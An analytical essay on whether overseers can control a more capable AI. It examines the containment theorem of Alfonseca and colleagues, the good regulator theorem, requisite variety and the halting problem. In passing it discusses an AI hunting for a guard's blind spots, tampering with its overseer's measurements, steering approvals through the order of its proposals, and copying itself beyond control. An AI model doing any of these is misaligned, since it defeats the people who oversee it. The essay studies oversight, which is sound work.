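# Whether overseers can simulate, and so control, a system more capable than themselves

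## The argument that a superior system cannot be simulated, and what its terms mean

The control problem is the question of how people could keep an artificial intelligence acting in their interests once it is more capable than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title is now the usual word for an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Most proposed solutions need an overseer, which is a person, team or weaker AI system responsible for keeping the more capable system's behaviour acceptable. The job is hard because of the capability gap, which is how far the system exceeds its overseer on the tasks in question. According to one widely repeated argument, a large gap makes the job impossible because the overseer would need a simulation of the system and could never build one.

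The argument's popular form comes from a January 2021 ScienceAlert article by the science writer David Nield, which popularised *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), a paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Nield wrote that controlling a superintelligence far beyond human comprehension "would require a simulation of that super-intelligence which we can ...", but that "if we're unable to comprehend it, it's impossible to create such a simulation".

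ScienceAlert has reissued the piece more than once. In the version of September 2022, which Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios* (2022) quotes, people must be able to "analyze (and control)" the simulation. That addition does the argument no favours: a faithful copy of a superintelligence is as hard to control as the original, so the requirement goes round in a circle. The words had gone again by June 2023, when Nield (2023), in *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, added a new opening about ChatGPT. The original wording is the one worth testing, and it comes to four premises:

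1. To control a system, an overseer needs a model of it.
2. That model must be a simulation that the overseer can analyse.
3. To build such a simulation, the overseer must comprehend the system.
4. An overseer cannot comprehend a system more capable than itself.

If all four premises are true, no overseer can control a more capable system, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Premises 2 and 3 are nearly Nield's own words, and premise 2 assumes premise 1. He assumes premise 4 from the outset by describing the superintelligence as beyond human comprehension. But premise 4 needs an argument if it is meant to cover every system more capable than its overseer, because people often follow proofs and designs that they could never have come up with.

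### What the paper proves without comprehension

Alfonseca and colleagues raise two concerns about incomprehension when introducing the problem, but use neither in their proof. They warn that a superintelligence could pursue objectives "potentially incomprehensible to humans, let alone controllable", and that people may find it hard to scrutinise what a machine has learned by trial and error.

The proof concerns an imaginary guard that receives the complete text of a system's program and the program's input, which is the state of the world. The guard must decide whether running the program on that input would harm humans. It blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. Because the guard must not cause the harm it is checking for, it has to simulate the program in isolation to work out what it would do. Using a simulation in this way to decide whether to let a system act is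 called simulation-based control. The proof shows that the guard's question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every possible program and input. A guard that could do so would also solve Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

The proof does not depend on the guard being ignorant. The guard has the whole program and the whole input, and the proof assumes that somebody has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. This is hard to reconcile with another claim in Nield's article, which he credits to the same researchers, that people cannot set a rule such as "cause no harm to humans" unless they understand what an AI is going to come up with. In the proof the rule is already in place, and the guard still fails. In *No finite rulebook can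 certify every safe program* (2026), the computer scientist Tomás Pérez-Acle extends the same reasoning to AI agents that submit code for approval. His gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time, and he describes the remaining obstruction as "computational, not informational".

The premise about comprehension therefore came from somewhere else, and the coverage of January 2021 suggests where. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, describes an algorithm that first simulates the AI and halts it if the behaviour looks harmful, but the description doesn't mention comprehension. Elsewhere in the release, Manuel Cebrian, who co-wrote the paper, remarks that some machines already do important work without their programmers fully understanding how they learned it. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop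 super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) also describes simulating and halting the AI, without claiming that the simulator must comprehend anything. Nield seems to have combined Cebrian's remark with the description of the algorithm.

Other accounts then repeated Nield's words together with the paper's. Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) introduced his sentences as an extract from the paper's media release, where they do not occur. HOLO's notice *Super-Intelligent AI Cannot Be Contained, Researchers Say* runs his phrase "far beyond human comprehension" straight into the paper's statement that the necessary simulation is "theoretically (and practically) impossible", so a reader would naturally attribute both to the paper. (The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, had "infeasible" instead of "impossible".)

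The premise may still be true, but the theorem does not support it, so no one can defend Nield's version by saying that mathematicians have proved it.

### Executing, predicting, abstracting, understanding

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating "simulate", "predict" and "comprehend" as interchangeable. To see how they differ, suppose a company wants to know what its payroll program will do next month.

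Somebody can run a copy of the program by installing it on a spare machine, feeding it next month's records and reading the payslips. This is a simulation, a process that reproduces another system's behaviour step by step, and it is an exact simulation because it reproduces all of that behaviour. It requires the program, the input and enough computing power, but no knowledge of tax law or code. It gives the answer for one particular input, and only when the run is over.

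The bookkeeper can predict that the total will rise by about four per cent, because everybody has just had a four per cent raise. She is using a predictive model that has nothing in common with the code. A predictive model is anything that forecasts some of a system's behaviour, whether or not it copies the system's workings.

Suppose an auditor only wants to know whether the program can ever pay the same person twice. He can write an abstraction, a simpler description that keeps only what is needed to answer a chosen question. He keeps the rules by which the program marks a payment as made and leaves out all salaries and tax rates. The abstraction is better for this purpose than a thousand runs of the copy because it covers records that nobody has tried, but it is useless for most other questions. If his colleagues can read it and reason with it, it is also an interpretable summary.

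The programmer, who mostly understands the program, can work out what it will do in a case that has never come up, such as an employee moving abroad in the middle of the month. Comprehensibility, in this sense, is the degree to which an overseer can use a description of a system to answer new questions about its behaviour. It depends on the reader as well as the description, because the programmer can learn a great deal from source code that means nothing to the bookkeeper.

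A manager who has to sign before any money leaves the bank has control over the program, but may be unable to do any of these things.

### A program that anyone can understand and nobody can predict

Pérez-Acle describes a program of a few lines that someone can understand without being able to predict what it will do. It is based on Goldbach's conjecture, unproven for nearly three centuries, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. The program takes the even numbers in order and looks for two primes that add up to each. When it finds a pair, it moves on to the next number. If it reaches an even number with no such pair, it performs a forbidden action, which in Pérez-Acle's example is opening a safe.

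A beginner can understand this code completely in ten minutes. She can then say what it will do at any given number, and what would change if somebody altered a line. But she can't say whether it will ever open the safe, because it will do so if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture.

Running a copy gives the overseer only limited assurance. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi reported in 2014 that they had checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ (a 4 followed by eighteen zeros) and found no counterexample. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats their record as the benchmark. A copy that checked a billion even numbers a second would take about 63 years to cover that range. The overseer can therefore be very confident that a program running at this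 speed will leave the safe shut for 63 years, but she can offer only an opinion about what it will do after that.

A person who cannot say whether the safe will open may still fully understand the program. She lacks a fact about prime numbers, and further study of the code would not supply it. The definition of comprehensibility above gives some support to the opposite view, because she cannot answer a question about the program's behaviour. But if this program does not count as understood, hardly any program does, and "comprehend" in premise 3 means "foresee everything", which is more than anybody asks of an overseer in other fields.

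The dependence also fails in the other direction, since people can predict what a program will do before they understand why. Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis, another old conjecture about primes, as a claim that a computer could check one whole number at a time, so there is a Riemann version of the program with the safe. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every deduction, and that the Lean community confirmed it the next day. The institute that offers a prize for the problem has yet to recognise the proof, and will not do so for at least two years. If the proof stands, people can now be certain that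 the Riemann program will never open its safe, although Alpöge says that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

### A network that anyone can run and nobody understands

Executing a system requires even less understanding than predicting what it will do. A large neural network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure of simple arithmetic for combining them with an input. Anyone with the weights, the procedure and suitable hardware can get the same output as the original from the same input and settings, without understanding why the weights produce that output. For large networks, nobody understands this more than partially.

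This is not specific to neural networks. A universal Turing machine, a theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine by mechanically following a written description of it. Alfonseca and colleagues list this among the basic terms of their paper. They also quote Turing's 1948 remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, kept under strict discipline, amounts to a universal machine. Given the weights and an enormous amount of time, that man could run a superintelligence by hand without learning what it was for. In practice, engineers test systems by running copies of them, whether or not they understand what is inside.

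Whether premise 3 is true now depends on what "which we can analyse" means. If analysing a simulation means watching what the copy does and checking it for harm, premise 3 is false, because making the copy took no comprehension. If it means working out from the inner workings how the system would behave on untried inputs, premise 3 is close to true by definition, but premise 2 becomes the much bolder claim that nobody can control a thing without understanding how it works inside. The manager with the payroll program is a small counterexample to that claim. No single reading makes both premises obvious, and Nield's two sentences sound compelling partly because a reader can switch between readings without noticing.

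A defender of the argument could reply that watching the copy helps only if the overseer recognises harm on seeing it, and that a superintelligence might do things whose consequences no human could judge. This is a serious worry, and it does arise from the capability gap, but it is about judging what a simulation produces, whereas Nield's worry was about building one.

### Capability is not computing power

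Premise 4 is about capability, meaning how well a system does at tasks such as planning, persuading or proving theorems. Limits on executing a copy are limits on computing power, meaning how many steps a machine can carry out and how much it can store. Having more of one often does not mean having more of the other. A company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies of a system that outwits all of its employees, but running them does not narrow the capability gap between the employees and the system. Similarly, the Goldbach program could take up the largest supercomputer on Earth and still only be good at finding pairs of primes.

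Computability theory, the branch of mathematics behind the theorem, ignores both differences. It concerns what a machine could work out given unlimited time and memory, and by that measure Turing's man with his pencil is the equal of any computer. In the formal part of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that takes in the state of the world, can act on the world, and can run any program that a universal Turing machine can run. A laptop with an internet connection fits that description, apart from its finite memory. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued similarly in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that a person could in principle carry out any program too, and that hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle. They add that a system may still be unpredictable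 in practice because it is complicated. Premise 4 requires this practical unpredictability, which the theorem does not address.

### How much control is enough

"Control" can mean total control or control with a tolerated error rate. Alfonseca and colleagues write of "total containment", which requires a guard to block every program that would harm humans, in every state of the world, and to let every harmless program run. Without the second condition the task would be trivial, since a guard could prevent all harm by blocking everything. Under the weaker kind of control, the overseer accepts some small chance of a wrong decision.

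The Goldbach program shows how much the two standards differ. An overseer who insists on total control cannot approve it until somebody proves the conjecture, while one who tolerates even a tiny risk would let it run on an ordinary computer now.

The theorem concerns only the stricter standard, as the paper acknowledges when it describes the best case in practice as an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". In an email quoted in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), Alfonseca wrote that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". Nield's answer to whether people could control one was "almost definitely not", a much stronger claim. The CSER researchers complained that many popular summaries had inflated the result in this way, as though it ruled out building any complex AI system without unintended consequences.

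People already accept the weaker standard whenever they open an app on a phone, since, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, no one can prove that doing so will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They are not sure that the same relaxed attitude would be safe with a superintelligence, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is convinced that it would not be. Berlinski, in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, quotes his view that AI can at best be made safer, never 100 per cent safe, and that anything less than 100 per cent is insufficient where human survival is at stake.

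Simple arithmetic partly supports Yampolskiy. A guard that errs at random, on average once in a million decisions, has about a 95 per cent chance of making at least one error in three million decisions, and a capable system that searched for the guard's blind spots would find one sooner. But this argument concerns how much risk is acceptable, and it leaves open how low an overseer could push the error rate. It also assumes that every error is irreversible. An overseer who can notice and undo bad decisions can tolerate one in a million, so Yampolskiy's standard is right only for errors that leave no one alive to correct them.

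## Whether control requires a model of the controlled system

According to premise 1, an overseer cannot control a system without a model of it. A well-known theorem of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, appears to prove this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to change model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone regulating a complex system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that more than 1,700 later works cite their paper. A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, is anything that keeps outcomes within bounds despite disturbances. An overseer is one kind of regulator, so if every good regulator needed a model, premise 1 would be true.

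### Eight disturbances and four responses

Under W. Ross Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety, the number of different responses available to a regulator limits its control, whether or not it has a model.

Suppose a machine has a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and its operator wants the pointer at 0. A disturbance moves the pointer forward from 0 by 0 to 7 steps. The operator sees how far it has moved and can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps. After a disturbance of three steps or fewer, she can return the pointer to 0. After a larger one, she cannot reach 0, but she can always bring the pointer to 4. This policy always leaves the pointer at 0 or 4, and no other policy could reduce these two outcomes to one. Each of her responses sends different disturbances to different positions, so at most four disturbances can end at the same position, one for each response, and the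 eight disturbances must therefore end in at least two positions.

In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Engineers usually express this in bits, where n bits distinguish 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. The disturbances amount to 3 bits and the responses to 2, which leaves 1 bit of variation that the operator cannot remove.

She could get around the limit by having more responses or by relaxing her target. If any position from 0 to 3 is acceptable, two responses are enough, because she can leave small disturbances alone and turn large ones back by four steps. A reset button that returned the pointer to 0 from anywhere would handle all eight disturbances with one response. The law doesn't cover such a button because it applies only when each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes.

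### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby explain regulation with the example of an airport. Snow, mechanical failures and changing demand are the disturbances, D. They affect the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, which make up the state of the system, S. The control tower responds with instructions, R, and S and R together determine the outcome, Z. The obvious test of a regulator is whether it always produces a good outcome.

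For the theorem, however, they call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. This test works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. But entropy depends only on how often each outcome occurs, so a control tower that made every plane crash would count as optimal.

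For any of the simplest optimal regulators, the theorem states that there is a mapping, h, that assigns exactly one response to each state of the system. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, in some state, the tower sometimes gives an instruction that leads to a delay and sometimes one that leads to a diversion. It could then shift a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower their entropy, so the tower was not optimal. In any state, therefore, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without doing any worse, which leaves one response per state.

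Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this mapping exists, but the mapping may be many-to-one. If a control tower's only instructions are "land" and "wait", millions of arrangements of aircraft map to each. Such a mapping is nothing like a simulation, and it need not even be a predictive model, since an instruction to wait is not a forecast.

The paper's title makes a much stronger claim. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex", meaning that they choose at random between responses with the same result. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that even the remaining claim uses a "rather silly" notion of a model. The proof assumes that the regulator receives the exact state of the system as its input. A device that copies its input to its output would therefore count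 as a model of any system, however complicated, for which copying was the best response.

Wentworth shows that the proof also works for a regulator that has only indirect evidence of the state, as long as the evidence is complete. But it then shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state, not that it has done so. Similarly, a driver who stops at every red light behaves as if she had worked out what the crossing traffic was about to do, though she may never think about it. A reader's comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the 1970 paper because its authors "don't clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of their theorem", and who ended up stating his own guess at what they had meant.

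### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a related but more rigorous result in control engineering than this theorem. It is usually summarized as saying that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, though *The Internal Model Principle* notes that "every word needs a footnote" in that summary.

For example, suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 100 km/h, and it adds 100 newtons of driving force for every km/h the car is below the set speed. On a hill that requires an extra 500 newtons, the car settles at about 95 km/h, because the cruise control supplies that force only when the car is 5 km/h too slow. A better design also keeps a running total of the shortfall and adds force in proportion to that total. The total grows until the car is back at 100 km/h, then stays constant and continues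 to supply the 500 newtons.

An engineer would call the running total an internal model of the hill, because the hill's pull on the car is constant and the total can hold a constant value by itself. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every ten seconds, like waves rocking a ship, a controller would need a component that can oscillate by itself with the same period.

The principle rests on demanding assumptions. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that its classical form requires both the controlled system and the source of the disturbances to be linear, which roughly means that effects are proportional to causes. The regulation must also become perfect in the long run and remain so if the system's properties change slightly. Neural networks are nonlinear. Versions of the principle exist for nonlinear systems, but they need extra assumptions about smoothness and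 stability, and there is no equally strong result for nonlinear systems in general.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract version of the principle that does not assume linearity. Here a model is a coarse-grained copy, in which each state represents a set of the original's states and the changes keep step with the original's. This version still requires that the system reach its target from every possible starting point and stay there permanently, and that the controller cannot influence the source of the disturbances. Baltieri and colleagues find another of its four assumptions difficult to motivate.

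The principle therefore gives premise 1 little support. The controller has to copy only the source of the disturbances, so the running total mirrors the hill but not the engine. Even that copy is necessary only for perfect regulation. Without any running total, a cruise control that responded ten times as strongly would hold the car within about half a km/h of its target, which is good enough for most drivers. Finally, the principle does not cover an overseer who counts the AI's own choices as the disturbances, because the AI may well react to her, whereas a hill does not react to cruise control.

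### Yampolskiy's use of the theorems

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) treats these results as evidence that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. He argues that control theory applies directly to superintelligence because engineers can redesign any controlled system so that a separate regulator makes the decisions. He combines premises 1 and 4 when he writes that people cannot model superintelligent systems, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control".

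This argument depends on two meanings of "model". One is a detailed account of how a system reaches its decisions, which people probably can't produce for a superintelligence. The other, used in Conant and Ashby's theorem, is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. An overseer who cuts the power whenever a system tries to reach the internet, and otherwise leaves it alone, has a model in this second sense, though she may be a bad overseer. The theorem also doesn't establish how well a regulator can do if it falls short of the optimum, as every human overseer does.

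Yampolskiy's second argument relies on the law of requisite variety. He argues that a superintelligence would face an almost unlimited range of situations, and that to have a safe response to each, it would have to be able to create new knowledge of every kind. Nobody could then limit its outputs without removing the variety it needs. Limits and variety do conflict, because any rule that forbids a type of action might one day forbid the only action that would have helped. But the law sets only a minimum number of responses, and a system can have far more than that. A surgeon has to improvise in many situations, for example, and a rule against operating while drunk still leaves her enough options.

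His argument is stronger when he quotes Ashby on "error-controlled" regulators, which respond only to errors that have already occurred. If such a regulator were completely successful, there would be no errors, and it would have no information to act on. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. Its brain makes the body produce more heat when the temperature of the blood falls, but this mechanism cannot start until the blood has cooled, and it serves only as a reserve. If an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air before it can chill the blood.

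An overseer who acts only on harm that has already happened is error-controlled, and can never reduce harm to zero. This is a serious limitation when the harm is a catastrophe that would leave no overseer. She therefore has reason to look for signs that come before the harm, and Ashby's argument does not rule this out. A cow's skin, for example, senses cold before the cow's blood cools.

### Repairing the theorem

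Perhaps a better theorem would support premise 1 where Conant and Ashby's does not. Their critics have proposed several.

Wentworth asks when a regulator must really store a model, as opposed to behaving as if it had one. Imagine a doctor going off duty, who has to leave the shortest possible note that will still let a colleague make the best decision whatever happens overnight. If the emergencies that might arise are varied enough, any difference in what the doctor has learned about the patient could turn out to matter. The note must then convey how likely each possible condition is, given all the evidence. Statisticians call this set of probabilities the Bayesian posterior, and Wentworth proves that a regulator has to store the equivalent of it under four conditions: its decisions must be optimal, its information must arrive in stages, storage must be costly, and later information must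 be able to present it with a wide enough range of problems. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes a different restriction, by allowing chance to affect the outcome.)

The fourth condition matters most for oversight. If the colleague only has to decide whether to continue one drug, a one-word note may be enough. Similarly, an overseer who has to answer a single question about a system, such as whether it is trying to copy itself to another computer, needs to keep only the information relevant to that question.

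Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, argue that every good regulator has a model of its environment, but they change what it means to have a model. They call something a good regulator if it and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave that set. For each state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it and treat that list as what the regulator "believes". If a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C, for example, the observer might interpret "heating on" as the belief that the room is in the cooler part of that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently as new readings come in and imply that the goal is being met.

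The theorem holds even for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that things are as they should be never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They add that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the regulator, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model. On this reading premise 1 is true, but it is hardly an obstacle to an overseer, since even a doorstop satisfies it.

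Ruffini wants a regulator to share something substantial with what it regulates, but not necessarily to contain a dynamic copy of it. He treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as two programs that exchange signals. He measures the complexity K of a string by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not. R is a good regulator if the record of the world's output has lower K with R switched on than with R switched off, and Δ is the difference in bits. R contains a model of W if M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) is greater than zero, which means that the shortest joint description of the two programs is shorter than their shortest separate descriptions combined.

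Ruffini's theorem starts from the assumption that short programs are more probable than long ones. It then limits the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the observed output x:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

Here C is a constant. The limit halves for each bit by which the shared information M falls short of Δ, so a ten-bit shortfall makes it about a thousand times smaller. Ruffini concludes that regulators with little shared information become exponentially unlikely as Δ grows.

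That is right for each individual pair, but it need not be right for such regulators as a group. Suppose a machine prints a long, random-looking string, but prints only zeros while its stop button is held down. A regulator that just holds the button down achieves a very large Δ and shares almost no information with the machine. Any one such machine is very improbable, because describing its output takes a long program, but there are so many possible machines like it that their combined probability can still be considerable. The exception is plausible in practice, since a stop button is one of the first things an overseer would ask for.

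### How little a thermostat measures

A thermostat can regulate the temperature of a room without a replica of the room. The temperature depends on the weather, the sunlight, the number of people, the oven and whether a window is open, and a replica would have to include all of these as well as the movement of the air. The thermostat only measures the temperature at one point on the wall and turns the heating on if it is too low. It doesn't need information about these causes because they all act on the temperature it measures. Its design does build in one fact about the room, which is that turning the heating on makes it warmer, so a thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake would make a cold room colder.

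The thermostat is error-controlled, so it responds only after the temperature has drifted a little. A homeowner who dislikes this can add an outdoor sensor to start the boiler when the weather turns cold, before the room does. Like the cow's skin, this sensor measures something that is about to disturb the temperature. The system now has one more measurement, but it is still far from a replica of the room.

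Premise 1 is therefore true in a weak form. A regulator needs some information about disturbances to the system it regulates, or about their effects, and its responses need to have roughly the effects its design assumes. The amount of information needed depends on the target and the tolerance, and may be very small.

A defender of Nield's argument could fairly answer that changes in the weather are not attempts to deceive a thermostat. Somebody who wanted the room to overheat could hold an ice cube against the sensor, and a capable AI system with an interest in its overseer's measurements might do something similar. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are constant or change only slowly. An overseer in this position needs measurements that the system can't tamper with, because even a complete replica of the system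 would not help her if its inputs were false.

These theorems also don't require a model that somebody can read. Conant and Ashby expected that a model might develop as a regulator improved, without anyone setting out to build it. Wentworth's regulator may encode its probabilities in any form that preserves them, and Ruffini's shared information is just a number of bits. The cow regulates its temperature very well, and nobody has to understand its model of the weather for it to do so. So even the strongest version of premise 1 doesn't support premise 2, which adds that the overseer must be able to analyse the model.

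### An overseer with two buttons

Overseers should worry most about the law of requisite variety, because a person in charge of an AI system often has very few responses. If she can only approve or block each action the system proposes, and the law applied in full, her two responses could at best halve the number of possible outcomes. But blocking works like the reset button on the dial, because nothing happens whatever the system proposed. Two responses can therefore be enough to prevent harm, provided that every harmful action needs her approval and she recognises it as harmful.

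Vetoes are much less useful for getting what the overseer wants. Suppose there are 1,024 ways to carry out a task, and only one of them suits her. If she can ask yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining options, she can find it in ten questions. If the system instead chooses which option to propose next, she may have to reject 1,023 of them first. In practice she would accept something tolerable long before that, and the order of the system's proposals would largely determine what she accepted.

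An overseer's decisions also depend on how much she can find out about the system. Yampolskiy quotes a result by Touchette and Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without that information. An overseer needs no information to block every action, but to stop the harmful ones and let the useful ones through, she needs new information for each decision. Ashby pointed out that a regulator has a limited capacity per second or per question. If the system takes a thousand actions in the time a person needs to review one, she must cover the other 999 with standing rules or delegate them to an automatic monitor. The quality of control then depends on the rules or the monitor, and her understanding of the system matters only to the extent that it shaped them.

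Better information cannot make up for a missing response, either. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't cool a room in a heatwave, even with a perfect weather forecast. If an AI system had already copied itself to computers that its overseer did not control, she might be able to use an exact simulation to predict everything it would do next, but her two buttons could not stop any of it.

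## What the halting problem shows about predicting harm

Premise 2 says that the overseer's model must be a simulation that she can analyse. A proof that only running a system can reveal whether it will do harm would strongly support this premise. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues can look like such a proof, because they write that any solution to the problem of detecting harm "must simulate the execution" of the program. If the theorem established this, no abstraction or forecast could replace a simulation.

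### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can do this correctly and in finite time for every program and input.

Suppose somebody had written a program called Halts that always predicted correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use Halts inside another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary runs Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If Halts outputs yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Halts outputs no, Contrary stops. When the programmer gives Contrary its own text, Contrary therefore loops if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts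 is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of Halts that is always right.

Running the program doesn't solve the problem either. If the program stops, the observer knows that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop later or run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues give examples such as whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, and whether two programs stop on exactly the same inputs. No algorithm can answer either question correctly in every case. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can count.

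### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues build their proof from three short functions:

- Harm(R, D) answers the guard's question: TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm and blocks or allows the run accordingly.
- HaltHarm(T, I) runs a program T on an input I. If that run ends, it then carries out HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

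T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone. The only harmful step in HaltHarm is HarmHumans, which runs only if T stops, so HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans if and only if T stops on input I.

Suppose someone had a version of Harm that was always right. To find out whether T stops on I, they could run Harm on the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Harm would return TRUE if T stops and FALSE if it runs forever. This would work for every T and I, so they would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. This kind of argument, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another, is called a reduction.

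The proof does not depend on the difficulty of defining harm, because HarmHumans could be any act that everybody agrees to forbid.

So far the theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program can run any program a universal Turing machine can run, can take any input such a machine could receive, and has the HarmHumans operation in its language. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no algorithm can do what Control is supposed to do.

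This conclusion doesn't follow for a particular machine. An interpreter is a program that runs whatever other program a user types in. Suppose programmers wrote one in a language that includes a HarmHumans command but never used the command, so that the interpreter only does calculations and prints the results. It satisfies the whole assumption, yet it will never carry out HarmHumans, and anybody can check this by searching its text. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will display undecidable behaviour. In one sense this is true even of the interpreter, because no algorithm can determine, for every program a user might type in, whether the interpreter will ever finish running it, but whether the interpreter will do harm is a different question.

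The corollary holds in the sense that Alfonseca and colleagues explain right after it, that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem. This limit applies to an overseer who must be able to judge any program.

### The proof does not use simulation

Alfonseca and colleagues say that a harm-checker must simulate the program in isolation, because checking for harm must not itself cause harm. This is a good reason to isolate a program if one runs it, but it gives no reason to think that running it is the only way to check.

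The proof does not depend on Harm simulating the program it judges. It requires only that Harm answer TRUE or FALSE, and it would work the same way if Harm read the code, consulted a table or used a method nobody has thought of yet. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guard whether or not the guard uses simulation.

A guard doesn't need to simulate some programs, as the interpreter shows, and simulating others doesn't help. For example, HaltHarm is harmless when T runs forever, so the guard should allow it, but a guard that simulates it will wait forever for T to finish. The theorem therefore counts as much against an overseer with a simulation as against one without, so it doesn't support Premise 2.

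### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The researchers at CSER replied to the paper that undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work on particular ones. They point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Researchers in formal verification have even proved mathematically that an operating system meets its specification.

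For one program with one input, the question of harm is always decidable, because either a trivial algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, as with the Goldbach program, but only because we lack a fact about that program, which somebody may discover.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains, and that a superintelligence could not help with epidemics, poverty and climate change under such restrictions. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary. It argues that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work, and that it would be odd to call a system superintelligent if it spent its time on programs that might never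 finish.

CSER is right about the logic, but its answer is advice for designers, and AI developers have mostly not followed it. Nobody writes a large neural network line by line to make a later proof possible. Developers also let AI agents write and run programs, which is close to what CSER suggests avoiding. An overseer who inherits such a system isn't helped by the fact that somebody could have built a more verifiable one.

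### What a small error rate can mean

The small but positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues concede comes from approximate methods. One crude method is to run a program for a long time and, if it has not stopped by then, declare that it never will. Waiting longer before declaring this leads to fewer mistakes.

Pérez-Acle shows, in a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, that no guard can be 99 per cent reliable on every program. Suppose a guard tossed coins as part of its work and gave the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds, whatever the program. An ordinary algorithm could then work through all the possible sequences of coin tosses, shorter ones first, and add up the probability of each verdict. The total for the right verdict, and only that total, would eventually pass one half. The algorithm would therefore always find the right verdict, which would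 solve the halting problem.

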